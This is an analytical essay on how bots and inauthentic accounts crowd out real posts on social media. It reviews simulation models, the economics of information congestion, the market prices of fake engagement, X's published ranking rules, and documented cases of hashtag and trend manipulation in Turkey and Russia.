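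Neither statement is well supported. The intermediate draft varied both settings, but in simulations without bots. In that version, real posts' appeal equaled their quality, so a heavier load weakened selection for good posts, much as it did in the model of Qiu and colleagues. This result was about ordinary users, but the abstract presented it as a result about manipulation.

The paper cites a supplementary figure for its claim of robustness. In the supplement to the December 2023 draft, this figure covers feeds of 1 to 128 posts and values of μ from 0.1 to 0.9, again without inauthentic accounts. By then the team had made appeal independent of quality, so without inauthentic accounts nothing in the model selects for or against good posts, and average quality has to stay near 0.9 at any load and feed length. The test could hardly have failed, and it doesn't show whether overload changes the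 damage that inauthentic accounts do.

The equation above gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. Take a user who follows 50 inauthentic accounts and 180 real ones, and vary the information load:

| Information load μ | Inauthentic share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.75 | 27% |

A higher load reduces the harm, because inauthentic posts depend on real users to pass them on, and users who mostly write their own posts pass on less. Feed length doesn't appear in the equation. The calculation ignores appeal, popularity and recency, so a full simulation could give different numbers, and perhaps a different pattern for very short feeds. The result is still a reason to doubt that load, as these models define it, makes people easier to manipulate.

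Overload in the everyday sense may also dilute inauthentic posts. The hub in the example above was the most overloaded of the ten users, but random recruitment affected it least because 50 inauthentic accounts are a small part of what it follows. This protection would disappear if people who follow very many accounts are less careful in choosing them, which seems fairly likely.

The intermediate draft described bots as exploiting "vulnerabilities created by information overload and finite attention". The published paper keeps that sentence but drops the phrase about overload and attention, which seems right. Attention is finite in the model by assumption, because everyone has a feed of 15 posts. The results show that inauthentic accounts can take space in those feeds from real ones, but not that this is easier when people have more to read.

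### What the simulations leave out

When a SimSoM user's turn to reshare comes, the probabilities in the formula add up to 100%, so even a user with a feed of 15 worthless posts passes one on. In the 2010 Twitter data, real people passed on very little of what they received. If people respond to a bad feed by sharing less or closing the app, the model overstates how much junk they pass on, but it also leaves out the harm of driving them away.

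The models give every inauthentic post a quality of zero, so any space these posts take from real ones counts as lost quality. Real operators often mix in ordinary material, and many automated accounts post only ordinary material. If inauthentic posts averaged half the quality of real ones, every loss in the results table would be half as large. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much space such accounts can occupy than of how much worse off readers are.

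The follower links never change during a simulation. Truong and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that people are slow to unfollow accounts that spread misinformation. Fixed links are probably harmless over a few days but may matter over months, because γ, the most important number in the model, represents something users decide. The model can't show whether flooding would lead users to unfollow an account, in which case flooding would reduce infiltration. Other simulations let the links change. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), switching on recommendations early instead of late made the network about 10% less clustered and its content 9% more diverse, although, according to the paper, such percentages are specific to its model.

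SimSoM also treats sharing as simple contagion, in which each exposure to a post has the same chance of leading to a reshare. For some ideas, people seem to need to hear the same thing from several sources before they pass it on, which researchers call complex contagion. Posts from a single inauthentic account would then not spread, but an operator with 20 accounts could make a claim look like common opinion by repeating it to the same person. Random recruitment might also lose some of its advantage over recruiting within one community, where people also hear the claim from each other. *MOSAIC* (2025) replaces the fixed formula for sharing with language models that simulate how users respond to posts. The result then depends on whether the same things lead language models and people to share a post.

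The largest gap is probably in how posts reach people. SimSoM's formula includes appeal, popularity and recency, which most ranking algorithms use in some form, but an inauthentic post can enter a feed only through an account that the user follows. Many platforms now fill much of the feed with recommendations from strangers. An account without followers is harmless in SimSoM but might not be on such a platform, although the platform could also learn to hide it. *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations* (Mehta et al., 2022) simulates Reddit with the site's published ranking rules to compare how coordinated activity fares under each. SimSoM has one generic rule, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to any particular platform.

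The differences between versions show how much such choices matter. In the intermediate draft, which treated quality and appeal as the same and let repeated shares of a post take up several places in a feed, quality fell to about a third at γ = 0.1 and to 8% with all three tactics. In the published version, it fell to below half and to 30%, respectively. Infiltration was the most harmful tactic in both versions, so the ranking of tactics is more reliable than the size of any loss, although the published version defines flooding narrowly.

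### Comparison with real data

Lou and colleagues tried to explain a pattern that the retracted model couldn't: on Facebook and Twitter, poor content seemed to spread about as widely as good content. Their model reproduced this pattern when they added a few moderately deceptive bots. With more bots or more deception, low-quality memes spread further than good ones, which matched what Vosoughi, Roy and Aral had found for false news on Twitter in 2018. Lou and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength, because studies define low quality in different ways. But it also makes the comparison a weak test, because a model that can produce either pattern, depending on two settings nobody has measured, would have fitted whichever one the data showed.

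The 2019 paper also compares its model with Twitter data that Shao and colleagues had collected. In those data, articles from low-credibility sources with more tweets from likely bots also had more tweets from likely humans, and the human tweets rose more than proportionally. Articles from fact-checkers showed no such pattern. The model produced a similar curve when γ was 0.5, meaning that each human followed half of all the bots, but the model's feeds had already collapsed at far lower values of γ. The Twitter pattern could also arise if bots tweeted articles that people were already sharing.

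Vosoughi and colleagues attributed the wider spread of false news to its novelty, but Truong and colleagues question this. They argue that removing bots as the original posters of a story does not remove their influence, because bots may have reshared it later in the chain. In SimSoM, inauthentic accounts increase the spread of low-quality posts more by gaining followers than by deception. Truong and colleagues' December 2023 draft described this as an apparent conflict with the novelty explanation. In the published results section, they accept that higher appeal makes low-quality posts spread further, which is consistent with that explanation, but in the discussion they still suggest that novelty may not be the main cause. The model can show that amplification by inauthentic accounts would be enough to make poor content spread widely, but not whether this happened on Twitter.

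SimSoM records exposures, meaning how many users had a post in their feed, whether or not they shared it. Public data rarely include this. Exposures outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one. Among posts with 10 to 1,000 reshares, a tenfold increase in reshares came with about 6.3 times as many exposures for inauthentic posts and 3.6 times as many for real ones. This may be because real posts circulate among people who follow each other, so each new reshare reaches many who have already seen the post, while inauthentic accounts have followers scattered at random. If real platforms behave the same way, an inauthentic post could reach many more people than a real post with the same number of shares, and share counts would understate its reach. The model assumes the random scattering, though, and the difference might shrink if real operators recruit most of their followers from one community.

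## Why is flooding cheap for the sender?

In the Indiana models, the researchers set the volume of inauthentic posts. On a real platform, somebody decides whether to send each batch based on what sending costs and what it might earn. Economists studied this choice in the 2000s, mostly with junk mail, spam and telemarketing calls in mind.

### Attention as a common resource

Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, treat a reader's attention as common property, like a fishing ground that anyone may use. No sender pays for the attention that its message takes from other messages, so together they overfish. The model works as follows:

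1. Many senders each decide whether to send the reader one message. All of them pay the same cost *c* per message, but they differ in what they would earn if she opened it.
2. The reader can't tell the messages apart from the outside, so she opens *k* of them at random.
3. If senders send *n* messages in total, each has a *k*/*n* chance of being opened.
4. Senders join in, most profitable first, until the last one only just breaks even.

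If *v*(*n*) is what the last sender earns from an opened message, the process stops when

(*k*/*n*) × *v*(*n*) = *c*

Suppose there are 100 possible senders. The best message earns its sender about $1 if the reader opens it, and each message further down the ranking earns a cent less, so *v*(*n*) = 100 − *n* cents. The reader opens 15 messages. Solving the equation gives *n* = 1,500/(15 + *c*), with *c* in cents.

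| Cost per message | Messages sent | Chance of being opened | Average earnings if opened | How many of the 15 best she opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 cents | 15 | 100% | 92.5 cents | 15 |
| 35 cents | 30 | 50% | 85 cents | 7.5 |
| 15 cents | 50 | 30% | 75 cents | 4.5 |
| 5 cents | 75 | 20% | 62.5 cents | 3 |
| Free | 100 | 15% | 50 cents | 2.25 |

When the cost of sending a message falls from 35 cents to 5, another 45 senders join the original 30, all with less valuable messages. The reader still opens 15 messages, but these include only three of the best 15, down from seven or eight.

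The last of the 75 senders has a 20% chance of earning 25 cents, so its expected earnings just cover the 5-cent cost of sending. Its message also lowers the other senders' chances and reduces their combined expected earnings by about 13 cents, but the last sender doesn't pay for that loss.

The example fixes the reader's attention at 15 messages. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) also assumes a fixed capacity, but in Anderson and de Palma's model the reader opens messages until the effort of opening one more outweighs the average benefit she expects. If cheap sending lowers that average, she opens fewer messages, and good messages face more competitors for fewer openings.

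The assumption that each sender sends only one message is harder to accept in a model of flooding. Anderson and de Palma defend it for cases where a second message wouldn't pay, but in the example it often would. At a cost of 5 cents, a second message raises the top sender's chance of being opened at least once from 20% to 36%, which is worth 16 cents. At 35 cents, a second message would lose money. Cheap sending therefore brings in weaker senders and also gives strong ones a reason to send more than once. *Shouting to be Heard in Advertising*, by the same two economists, drops the assumption. In its model, more profitable advertisers send more messages to break through the clutter, and the clutter leads others to send more too, although all the advertisers would prefer fewer messages overall.

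### When a charge on sending helps

A charge on each message makes senders do some of the screening. Van Zandt points out that senders are better placed than receivers to screen messages, because they know what their messages contain.

Suppose the true cost of a message is 5 cents and the authorities add a charge of 10 cents. The number of messages falls from 75 to 50, and the average opened message is worth 75 cents instead of 62.5. Total earnings, minus the true cost, rise from about $5.60 to $8.75. But $5 of that goes to the authorities, so the senders keep only $3.75, and everyone except the very best sender is worse off than before. If the authorities share the $5 equally among all 100 possible senders, nobody is worse off.

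Van Zandt found that, where communication is cheap, a charge benefits all the senders if the money is returned to them or if they know enough about whom they are writing to. A simple example of the second condition has two shops, a bookshop and a bait shop, and two customers, a keen reader and a keen angler. Each shop earns $1 if its own kind of customer opens its message and 10 cents if the other one does. Each customer opens only one message, chosen at random. When sending is free, both shops write to both customers, and each earns 55 cents on average. With a charge of 6 cents per message, writing to the wrong customer no longer pays, because it brings in only 5 cents on average. Each shop then writes only to its own customer and keeps 94 cents, even without a refund.

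In Anderson and de Palma's model, readers also gain from the charge if the messages that earn senders most tend to benefit readers most. The charge removes the least useful messages, so the rest are more useful on average and the reader opens more. In the 100-sender example, if the reader's benefit rises in step with the sender's earnings and each extra message takes proportionally more effort, she opens between 17 and 18 of 54 messages under the 10-cent charge.

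None of this applies when readers have attention to spare. If sending cost 90 cents in the example, only ten senders would write, and the reader would open all ten messages and want more. Subsidizing senders would then do more good than charging them. A single charge for everyone therefore hurts readers who receive few messages, as well as the senders it prices out.

A more serious problem arises when the most profitable messages are the least useful. Anderson and de Palma call this "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the rule that bad money drives out good. Suppose 300 scammers and 100 local groups can each send a reader one message, and she opens 15. An opened scam earns its sender $1, while an opened notice is worth 20 cents to the group that sent it. If sending is free, everybody sends, and about four of the 15 messages she opens are notices. A charge of 2 cents per message stops all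 the notices but none of the scams, because each message has about a 5% chance of being opened, which makes a notice worth about 1 cent to send and a scam about 5 cents.

This seems the more worrying case for social media. Most people earn nothing from a post, while a fraudster or a paid propagandist may earn a good deal, so willingness to pay is a poor measure of what readers want. A charge would still hurt an operator who needs thousands of posts much more than somebody who writes two a day, which is a point in its favour. Which effect is larger depends on how much each post is worth to the operator, and that value is an assumption in the models.

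Anderson and de Palma also show that a charge alone can't produce the best outcome when attention is congested, because readers ignore what senders gain from being read and so open too few messages. In theory a subsidy for reading would fix this, but readers could claim it for messages they hadn't read. Jinushi, in *Costly Advertising and Information Congestion*, adds that advertisers may settle into any of several stable patterns, some much more congested than others, which makes ordinary policies less reliable. Jinushi proposes changing the cost per message several times to move advertisers from a bad pattern to a good one.

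Newer work applies the idea to generative AI. In Anderson and de Palma's model, all senders face the same cost. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, instead assume that AI makes low-quality content much cheaper to produce while good content stays expensive, which would give junk a further advantage in the competition. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) argues that the volume of AI content could leave people worse off even if every copyright dispute were settled, because each producer ignores the extra searching it causes for everyone else.

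### What fake engagement costs now

Fake activity on social media costs far less than bulk mail. When Anderson and de Palma wrote, the cheapest bulk mail in the United States cost 13.1 cents an item to post, and 46% of it still went unopened.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes an experiment that the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence ran from September to November 2025. The team used 28 of its own inauthentic accounts to publish 126 non-political posts on seven platforms, then bought engagement for them from commercial sellers. According to the main description of the experiment, €252 bought 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 inauthentic accounts. That is about 99,000 items at roughly a quarter of a cent each.

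The €252 figure is less certain than the counts. The summary gives the same sum for a separate test with paid advertisements, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit puts the experiment's ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers at about $230. The main purchase therefore probably cost a few hundred euros, and even at double the price, each item would have cost about half a cent.

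In an earlier round of the experiment, reported in NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*, €300 bought about 54,000 comments, likes, views and followers, at a little over half a cent each. The mix of purchases differed between the rounds, so this is weak evidence that the price fell.

Platforms now remove more of the accounts involved. Five weeks after the 2025 purchase, an average of 50.4% had gone, compared with 13% in 2024. The average gives each platform equal weight, so it doesn't mean that half of the 30,011 accounts disappeared. Bluesky was new to the test, but leaving it out changes the figure only to 49.7%. The differences between platforms are much larger:

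| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still up after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (a Russian network) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The TikTok entry has two values because the experiment's results table and text disagree. Either way, TikTok removed some of the engagement but left nearly all the accounts in place. Bluesky did the reverse, and VKontakte nearly did. Removing an account evidently does not always remove the likes it gave, so the headline figure of 50.4% overstates how much of the purchase the platforms undid.

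Platforms also tend to remove accounts late. On average, 76.5% of the order arrived within 72 hours, down from about 96% the year before. Retweets on Twitter peaked within minutes of a link's arrival, so an account removed in the fifth week has probably already had whatever effect it would have on a particular post.

Later removals could deter flooding by forcing sellers to replace their accounts and raise their prices, but the evidence for this is mixed. X removed 82% of the accounts and became the most expensive platform for a standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers. VKontakte removed even more, yet the same basket became cheaper there. The price of a ready-made VKontakte account did rise sharply, to about 72 euro cents, while an Instagram account cost less than one cent.

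Sellers don't seem to need much revenue to stay in business. The Latvian unit traced about $265,000 over roughly 26 months, or around $10,000 a month, to the payment address of one seller, apparently based in Russia. The seller may well have used other addresses. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that such accounts mostly promote cryptocurrency scams, advertising and other non-political material, roughly as Gresham's law of junk mail predicts.

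### The price of verifying an account

Most platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number, and there is now a market in these confirmations for fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the price of these confirmations every day for more than 500 platforms. According to the index's *Methodology*, its averages give more weight to offers with more stock.

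Between July 2024 and July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, from about $0.10 for X and Instagram to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

A listed price can understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. Buyers can also choose accounts from cheaper countries, because a Facebook account registered in one country can post about another country's election without most users noticing. High prices for accounts registered in Japan may therefore do little to protect Japanese readers on Facebook.

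On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see an account's phone number and therefore its country, so an operator has more reason to buy numbers from the country being targeted. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but there was no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Demand from influence operations is a plausible cause, but we can't tell from prices who was buying or whether any voter saw what the accounts posted.

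### What the money buys

The NATO experiment has the same limit. It measured how many likes, comments, shares and views the team could buy and how long they lasted, not human attention. The team wrote the posts, and possibly none of the 27,653 views it bought came from a person. Bought likes take no space in anyone's feed, though they may affect how a platform ranks a post. Bought shares take up space only if the sharing accounts have real followers.

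In the congestion model, these prices measure *c*, the cost of sending, but not *k*/*n*, the chance that somebody looks. At a quarter of a cent per share, if one share in a thousand led to one person seeing the post, each exposure would cost €2.50, which is expensive.

The advertising test came closer to measuring an audience. The team spent €130 on advertisements that received 206,234 views and 200 likes, which it expected to come from the platforms' ordinary users. The views cost about 63 cents per thousand, roughly ten times the price of fake views on X, where €10 bought 156,000. The advertising figure is still a platform's count of views, which doesn't show how many people stopped to read.

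## Does ranking a feed protect it from volume?

In a time-ordered feed like the one in the 15-post example, posting more increases exposure directly, whatever the posts are like. Ranking weakens that link because each post has to outscore others before anyone sees it. How well this protects the feed depends on which inputs the score uses and whether an operator can fake them.

### How X chooses 35 posts

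X is a good platform to examine because it publishes the code behind its main feed, For You. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X released the feed's working weights on 13 August 2026. X has changed some of them several times since. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update* describes the changes in the newest version, which dates from the first days of December 2026.

In the notes to its May release, X (2026) sets out the main steps. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code done with AI help, supplies the numbers of posts:

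1. One system collects recent posts from accounts that the reader follows. Another searches the rest of X for posts that match the reader's past behaviour. Together they produce a few thousand candidates.
2. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen and posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted.
3. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that this particular reader will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on.
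4. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and of posts from strangers.
6. It keeps the 50 best posts, runs a last check for spam and banned material, and shows 35.

So the score is

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

In the December version, a like has a weight of 0.708, copying the post's link has a weight of 20, and pressing "not interested" has a weight of −55.72. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of copying its link and a 0.1% chance of pressing "not interested". Counting only those three actions, the post scores about 0.12. If the chance of "not interested" rises to 0.5%, the score falls to about −0.11, and the post ranks below every post with a positive score. Spam that leads one reader in 200 to press "not interested" can therefore rank lower,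 however many copies the operator sends.

These weights change quickly. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the August release cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, and the penalty for "not interested" has grown by more than a quarter since then. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes a promise by Elon Musk, X's owner, that open code would let outsiders determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users will probably see. That seems optimistic in the case of a flood, because a trained model makes the predictions, and nobody can tell from the weights how it would respond to a new kind of spam.

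### One account posting 100 times, or 100 accounts posting once

The rule aimed most directly at volume is the limit on repeated authors. In the August settings, an author's best post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. The multiplier for a post that ranks below *n* others by the same author is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^*n*

so it never drops below a quarter.

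The reader who looks at 15 posts follows 45 people who have each posted once. Their posts score 1.00, 0.98, 0.96 and so on down to 0.12, and she sees the top 15, which score 0.72 or more. An operator then adds 100 automated posts, all with the same score. The table shows how many of the 15 places the automated posts take if she follows the accounts that post them.

| Score of each automated post | One account posts all 100 | 100 accounts post one each |
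|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 10 |
| Any score, in a time-ordered feed | about 10 | about 10 |

The reduction lowers the score of the single account's second post from 0.91 to 0.57, so it misses the cut, as do the 98 posts after it. Posts from the hundred separate accounts keep their full scores and take up as much of the feed as they would without ranking. Separate accounts cost more, but phone verification for an X account sells for about ten cents.

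Posting 100 times can help a single account, because the ranking picks its best post. If its posts' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one post has about a 28% chance of making the 15, while the best of 100 is almost certain to. The account still gets only one place. However, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) explains that this limit applies only within one ranked batch. A reader who opens the app ten times a day could see the same account ten times if it has a new post ready each time. The limit also applies to people, so a friend who posts forty holiday photographs loses most of her places too.

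Two other rules work against the hundred accounts. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 0.75. If the reader followed none of the bots, a score of 0.91 would become 0.68 and all 100 posts would miss the cut. The program also marks down posts that resemble each other, so a hundred versions of one slogan should do worse than a hundred different posts. According to Mick, the code also has a stricter rule that would show only one copy of an image posted by several accounts, but it is switched off.

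Followers remain valuable in this system, as they were in the Indiana group's simulations. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 visibility checks that X skips when the reader follows a post's author. X also started to favour accounts that follow each other, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in July in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. In the August settings, a post with a 5% predicted chance of a reply earns 0.19 points for that chance if it comes from a stranger, 0.25 if the reader follows the author and 1.0 if they follow each other. Bots that persuade people to follow them back therefore get higher scores and face fewer visibility checks, in addition to gaining places in those people's feeds.

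### Faking the reactions

Ranking relies on engagement signals, which operators can buy for a fraction of a cent each. Bought likes affect ranking less directly on X, where the weights multiply predictions about one reader, not counts of what other people have done. A thousand bought likes therefore don't add a thousand times 0.708 to a post's score. Sites that rank posts by counting votes, as Reddit and Digg have done, are more exposed to bought engagement.

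Counts do matter elsewhere in X's code. X tries out one fresh post from a smaller account at around the 16th place in a feed, to give newcomers a chance. In the December version, the account must have under 50,000 followers, early likes help decide which post gets the trial, and the trial ends after two hours or 200 views. Mick also reports that a post gains another way to reach strangers at its first like and again at its 32nd. Buying 32 likes would probably cost well under a euro. Delay may be a bigger obstacle than price, since sellers can take days to deliver, but an operator who controls the accounts directly doesn't have to wait.

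The trial place is a single place. If a bot's post wins it, a human newcomer's post loses it.

Fake reactions may also affect the model's predictions, because it learns from records of what accounts have liked and shared. The published code doesn't show how well X cleans those records. A post can also succeed without fake reactions if real people respond to it. In Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, researcher Ziv Epstein explains that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. His team found that X's feed didn't match the values users said they held. A bot that starts arguments could do well in a feed ranked by engagement.

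### Fake trends in Turkey

The clearest measurement of fake signals displacing real ones comes from Twitter, before it became X. Twitter published a list of trending topics, based on how many recent tweets contained a given word or phrase. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019, revised 2021), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, found that operators in Turkey had been placing topics on this list since 2015. An attack had four steps:

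1. An operator used several hundred accounts to tweet the chosen phrase, nearly all within a few minutes. Each account tweeted it once, along with random dictionary words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".
2. The accounts deleted these tweets, usually within ten minutes.
3. Twitter updated its list every five minutes but didn't check whether the tweets it had counted still existed. The phrase appeared on the list, most often in the top five.
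4. Anyone who clicked on the phrase found an almost empty page, which the operator's client could fill first.

Some of the accounts were bots, while others belonged to real people who had handed over their passwords in return for free followers. Elmas and colleagues signed up an account of their own to one of these schemes. Over six months, the account tweeted and deleted 563 times.

To find past attacks, the researchers used a 1% sample of all tweets that also recorded deletions. After labelling more than 6,000 trends by hand, they settled on a rule that counted a trend as attacked if the sample held at least four deleted tweets made of random words, equivalent to about 400 on the whole platform, and if more than 45% of all the trend's random-word tweets had been deleted. Against the hand labels, the rule wrongly flagged no trends and missed about 1% of attacks. It identified 32,895 attacked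 trends between June 2015 and September 2019, involving more than 108,000 accounts.

For the shares, the team recorded the lists every five minutes from 18 June to 1 September 2019. On an average day, fake topics made up these proportions of all the topics that reached the top places:

| List | Top 10 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 26.7% | 47.5% |
| World | 19.7% | 13.7% |

The attackers' share of Turkey's top five topics peaked at 68.4%, four days before the rerun of Istanbul's 2019 election. Elmas and colleagues looked for the same kind of attack in other countries and couldn't confirm any, so operators in one country had taken about a fifth of the topics in the worldwide top ten.

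A list of ten topics is always full, so every fake entry keeps a real one out. This makes crowding out much easier to establish here than in a feed. In at least 90.6% of cases the attack created the trend from scratch, so few of the fake topics were already popular. If anything, the percentages understate the loss, because they count topics rather than time and fake topics stayed longer. Their median stay was 105 minutes, against 60 for other topics that entered the top ten. If the mean stays equalled these medians, fake topics would have held nearly 40% of the time available in the Turkish top ten.

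Reaching the trending list doesn't guarantee attention. One attack promoted a café's hashtag that only the bots tweeted. Another promoted a slogan meaning "Syrians Get Out!", which the wider public took up and argued over. Elmas and colleagues didn't measure how many people looked at either, or how many would have read about the topics kept off the list. Attacked trends also tended to appear at night, when fewer ordinary topics were entering the list.

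Twitter could have closed this loophole by ignoring deleted tweets. The team reported it to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. Even with the loophole closed, operators could have left their tweets up, as they had before 2015. The deeper weakness was that the list rewarded a burst of posts from many accounts, which a limit on repeated authors doesn't catch. The measurements end in 2019, so they don't show how easily operators could do this on X now.

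### What time order changes

If operators can fake the signals behind a ranking, a platform could drop the ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested a version of this in a simulation with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on an American survey respondent. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. Feeds held ten posts, five from followed accounts and five from strangers. In the basic version, the strangers' posts were ones that already had many reposts. In the time-ordered version, they were the newest.

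Attention became much more evenly spread when posts were shown in time order. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one user has everything. It fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. The most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, but the average user had 6.9 in both versions, so time order redistributed followers without increasing the total.

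It also strengthened the link between how partisan users were and how many followers and reposts they got. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are neutral. The original link was weak, with a correlation of about 0.1, and language models may not react to extreme posts as people do.

The simulation had no bots, and its users all had the same chance of acting at each step. Time order gave them similar exposure because they posted at similar rates. If one user had posted a hundred times as often as the others, the time-ordered half of the feed would have given that user about a hundred times the exposure. Time order helps unknown users when nobody floods the feed, but it would also help an operator who posts in bulk.

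A ranked feed can resist volume better than a time-ordered one and still show people worse material. Larooij and Törnberg cite a study by Bandy and Diakopoulos, which found that Twitter's time-ordered feed carried less low-quality news than its ranked one. Larooij and Törnberg also cite research suggesting that people use time-ordered feeds less, which gives platforms a commercial reason to avoid them.

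*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares volume with position more directly, in another simulation where 13,835 AI users read real posts from X. Moving verified news to prominent places in their feeds raised engagement with it more than adding extra news did. The effect of adding news went in the same direction in a study with human subjects. If the comparison also holds for people, an operator of automated accounts should care more about getting a few posts to the top than about publishing thousands, and would spend money on faking ranking signals.

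### Do unknown people pay for the defence?

A platform can keep a flood of automated posts out of people's feeds and still leave real newcomers worse off. Suppose 100 new accounts join in a week and 90 of them belong to real people. The platform can't tell which, so it multiplies every newcomer's score by 0.9. A newcomer's post worth 0.82 then scores 0.74 and makes the 15 in the earlier example. If 900 bots also join, only 9% of new accounts are real, and the platform lowers the multiplier to 0.09. The same post now scores 0.07 and disappears from the feed along with the bots' posts. Established accounts take the places that newcomers lost, and a count of the automated posts people saw would not reveal that loss.

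In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict that when AI-written posts fill feeds, both ranking algorithms and users will fall back on large follower counts, blue checks and existing fame, leaving ordinary people less visible.

*After One-Click Video* reaches a similar conclusion from the platform's finances. Free platforms need creators who attract advertisers, so under a flood they will protect accounts that have already done so and make it harder for new ones to get in. Testing the newcomers properly would take too much of users' attention. If users normally spend 10% of their time on untested videos, testing ten times as many would take all of their time. In the paper's toy model, with a fixed number of test views, nearly all the videos that reach the largest audience are good when new uploads triple, but only about 12% are good when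 uploads grow tenfold. The parameters are illustrative, and the point of failure ranges from about three to about forty times the normal number of uploads when the parameters are doubled or halved one at a time.

Neither work measured whether unknown people lose exposure, since one is a forecast and the other an argument with a toy model. The paper mentions a real case outside social media, a science fiction magazine that closed submissions in February 2023 after receiving more than 500 AI-generated stories in twenty days. Although its editors had caught those stories, the closure also kept human writers from submitting.

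X's code offers some support for the worry. Posts from strangers get lower scores and face more checks. Labels such as "fast reply spam" and "llm slop" can count against a reply for 30 days. Mick notes that big accounts were already exempt from these labels before X relaxed the rules for everyone else. A small account that the filter mistakes for a bot can therefore be penalized in ways that a famous account would not be.

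X does, however, reserve a place for newer voices. In August it was open to accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and by December the limit had risen to 50,000. That may not help the least known, who now compete with much larger accounts for the same place. The published weights also include no bonus for having more followers, although a model that learns from past reactions could still come to favour familiar accounts.

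X could settle this question with its own records by comparing how many people see a new human account's first posts before and during a flood, and checking whether established accounts gain the views that newcomers lose. The clearest test would be a flood confined to one language or topic, with newcomers elsewhere for comparison.

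## Have bots drowned out real speech on hashtags?

An account without followers can't reach feeds built from followed accounts, but it can reach people who search for a hashtag by including that hashtag in its posts. If the results appear in time order, it takes few posts to flood a small topic. Suppose people post ten times an hour under the hashtag of a local protest, and one operator adds 90 automated posts an hour. Someone who looks at the newest 15 results will see one or two from people.

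Thomas, Grier and Paxson, in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, call this message dilution and treat it as censorship by people who don't control the network. A government can block a website or order a platform to remove a post, but someone without that power can still bury the post. *Spamming social media to mute political dissent* (2013), a blog post about similar research, calls such spam "the new face of censorship". The comparison is fair from the searcher's point of view, although a buried post is still available to anyone who follows its author, has a link to it or keeps scrolling. Flooding is also easier to deny than removal, because it can pass for ordinary spam.

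Verkamp and Gupta, in *Five Incidents, One Theme*, examined five cases of political spam on Twitter during 2011 and 2012. Two concerned China, and the others took place in Syria, Russia and Mexico.

### Russian election hashtags in 2011

The Russian case has the best data, because Thomas and colleagues could use Twitter's own records of logins, registrations and searches. After Russia's disputed parliamentary election in December 2011, protesters gathered in Moscow's Triumfalnaya Square and argued with government supporters on Twitter. Bots then posted gibberish and partisan jeers under the hashtags both sides were using.

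The researchers started with the hashtag for the square and added others that the same accounts had used, which gave them 20 hashtags and 46,846 accounts. They classed 25,860 of the accounts as bots. Twitter's spam detection had already suspended most of these, and the researchers found the rest through patterns in how the operator had registered them.

Over two days the bots sent 440,793 tweets and the other accounts sent 876,774, so bots produced about a third of the total. Their share of the tweets on the hashtags was probably higher, because the count for other accounts seems to include everything they tweeted on those days, whether or not it was about the election. The bots also posted in bursts, peaking at 1,846 tweets a minute.

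Each bot tweeted about 17 times, compared with 42 times for the average ordinary account. The volume came from the number of accounts, so limiting how often each account could post would have done little to reduce it. The operator had probably bought the accounts from a seller who, the researchers estimated, had a stock of 975,283. This attack used about 3% of them.

The same bots had already sent nearly 1.8 million tweets between May and the attack, four times as many as they sent during it. They gained an audience in the attack by using hashtags. Thomas and colleagues point out that nobody was there to see the earlier tweets, which had no hashtags and came from accounts with no real followers.

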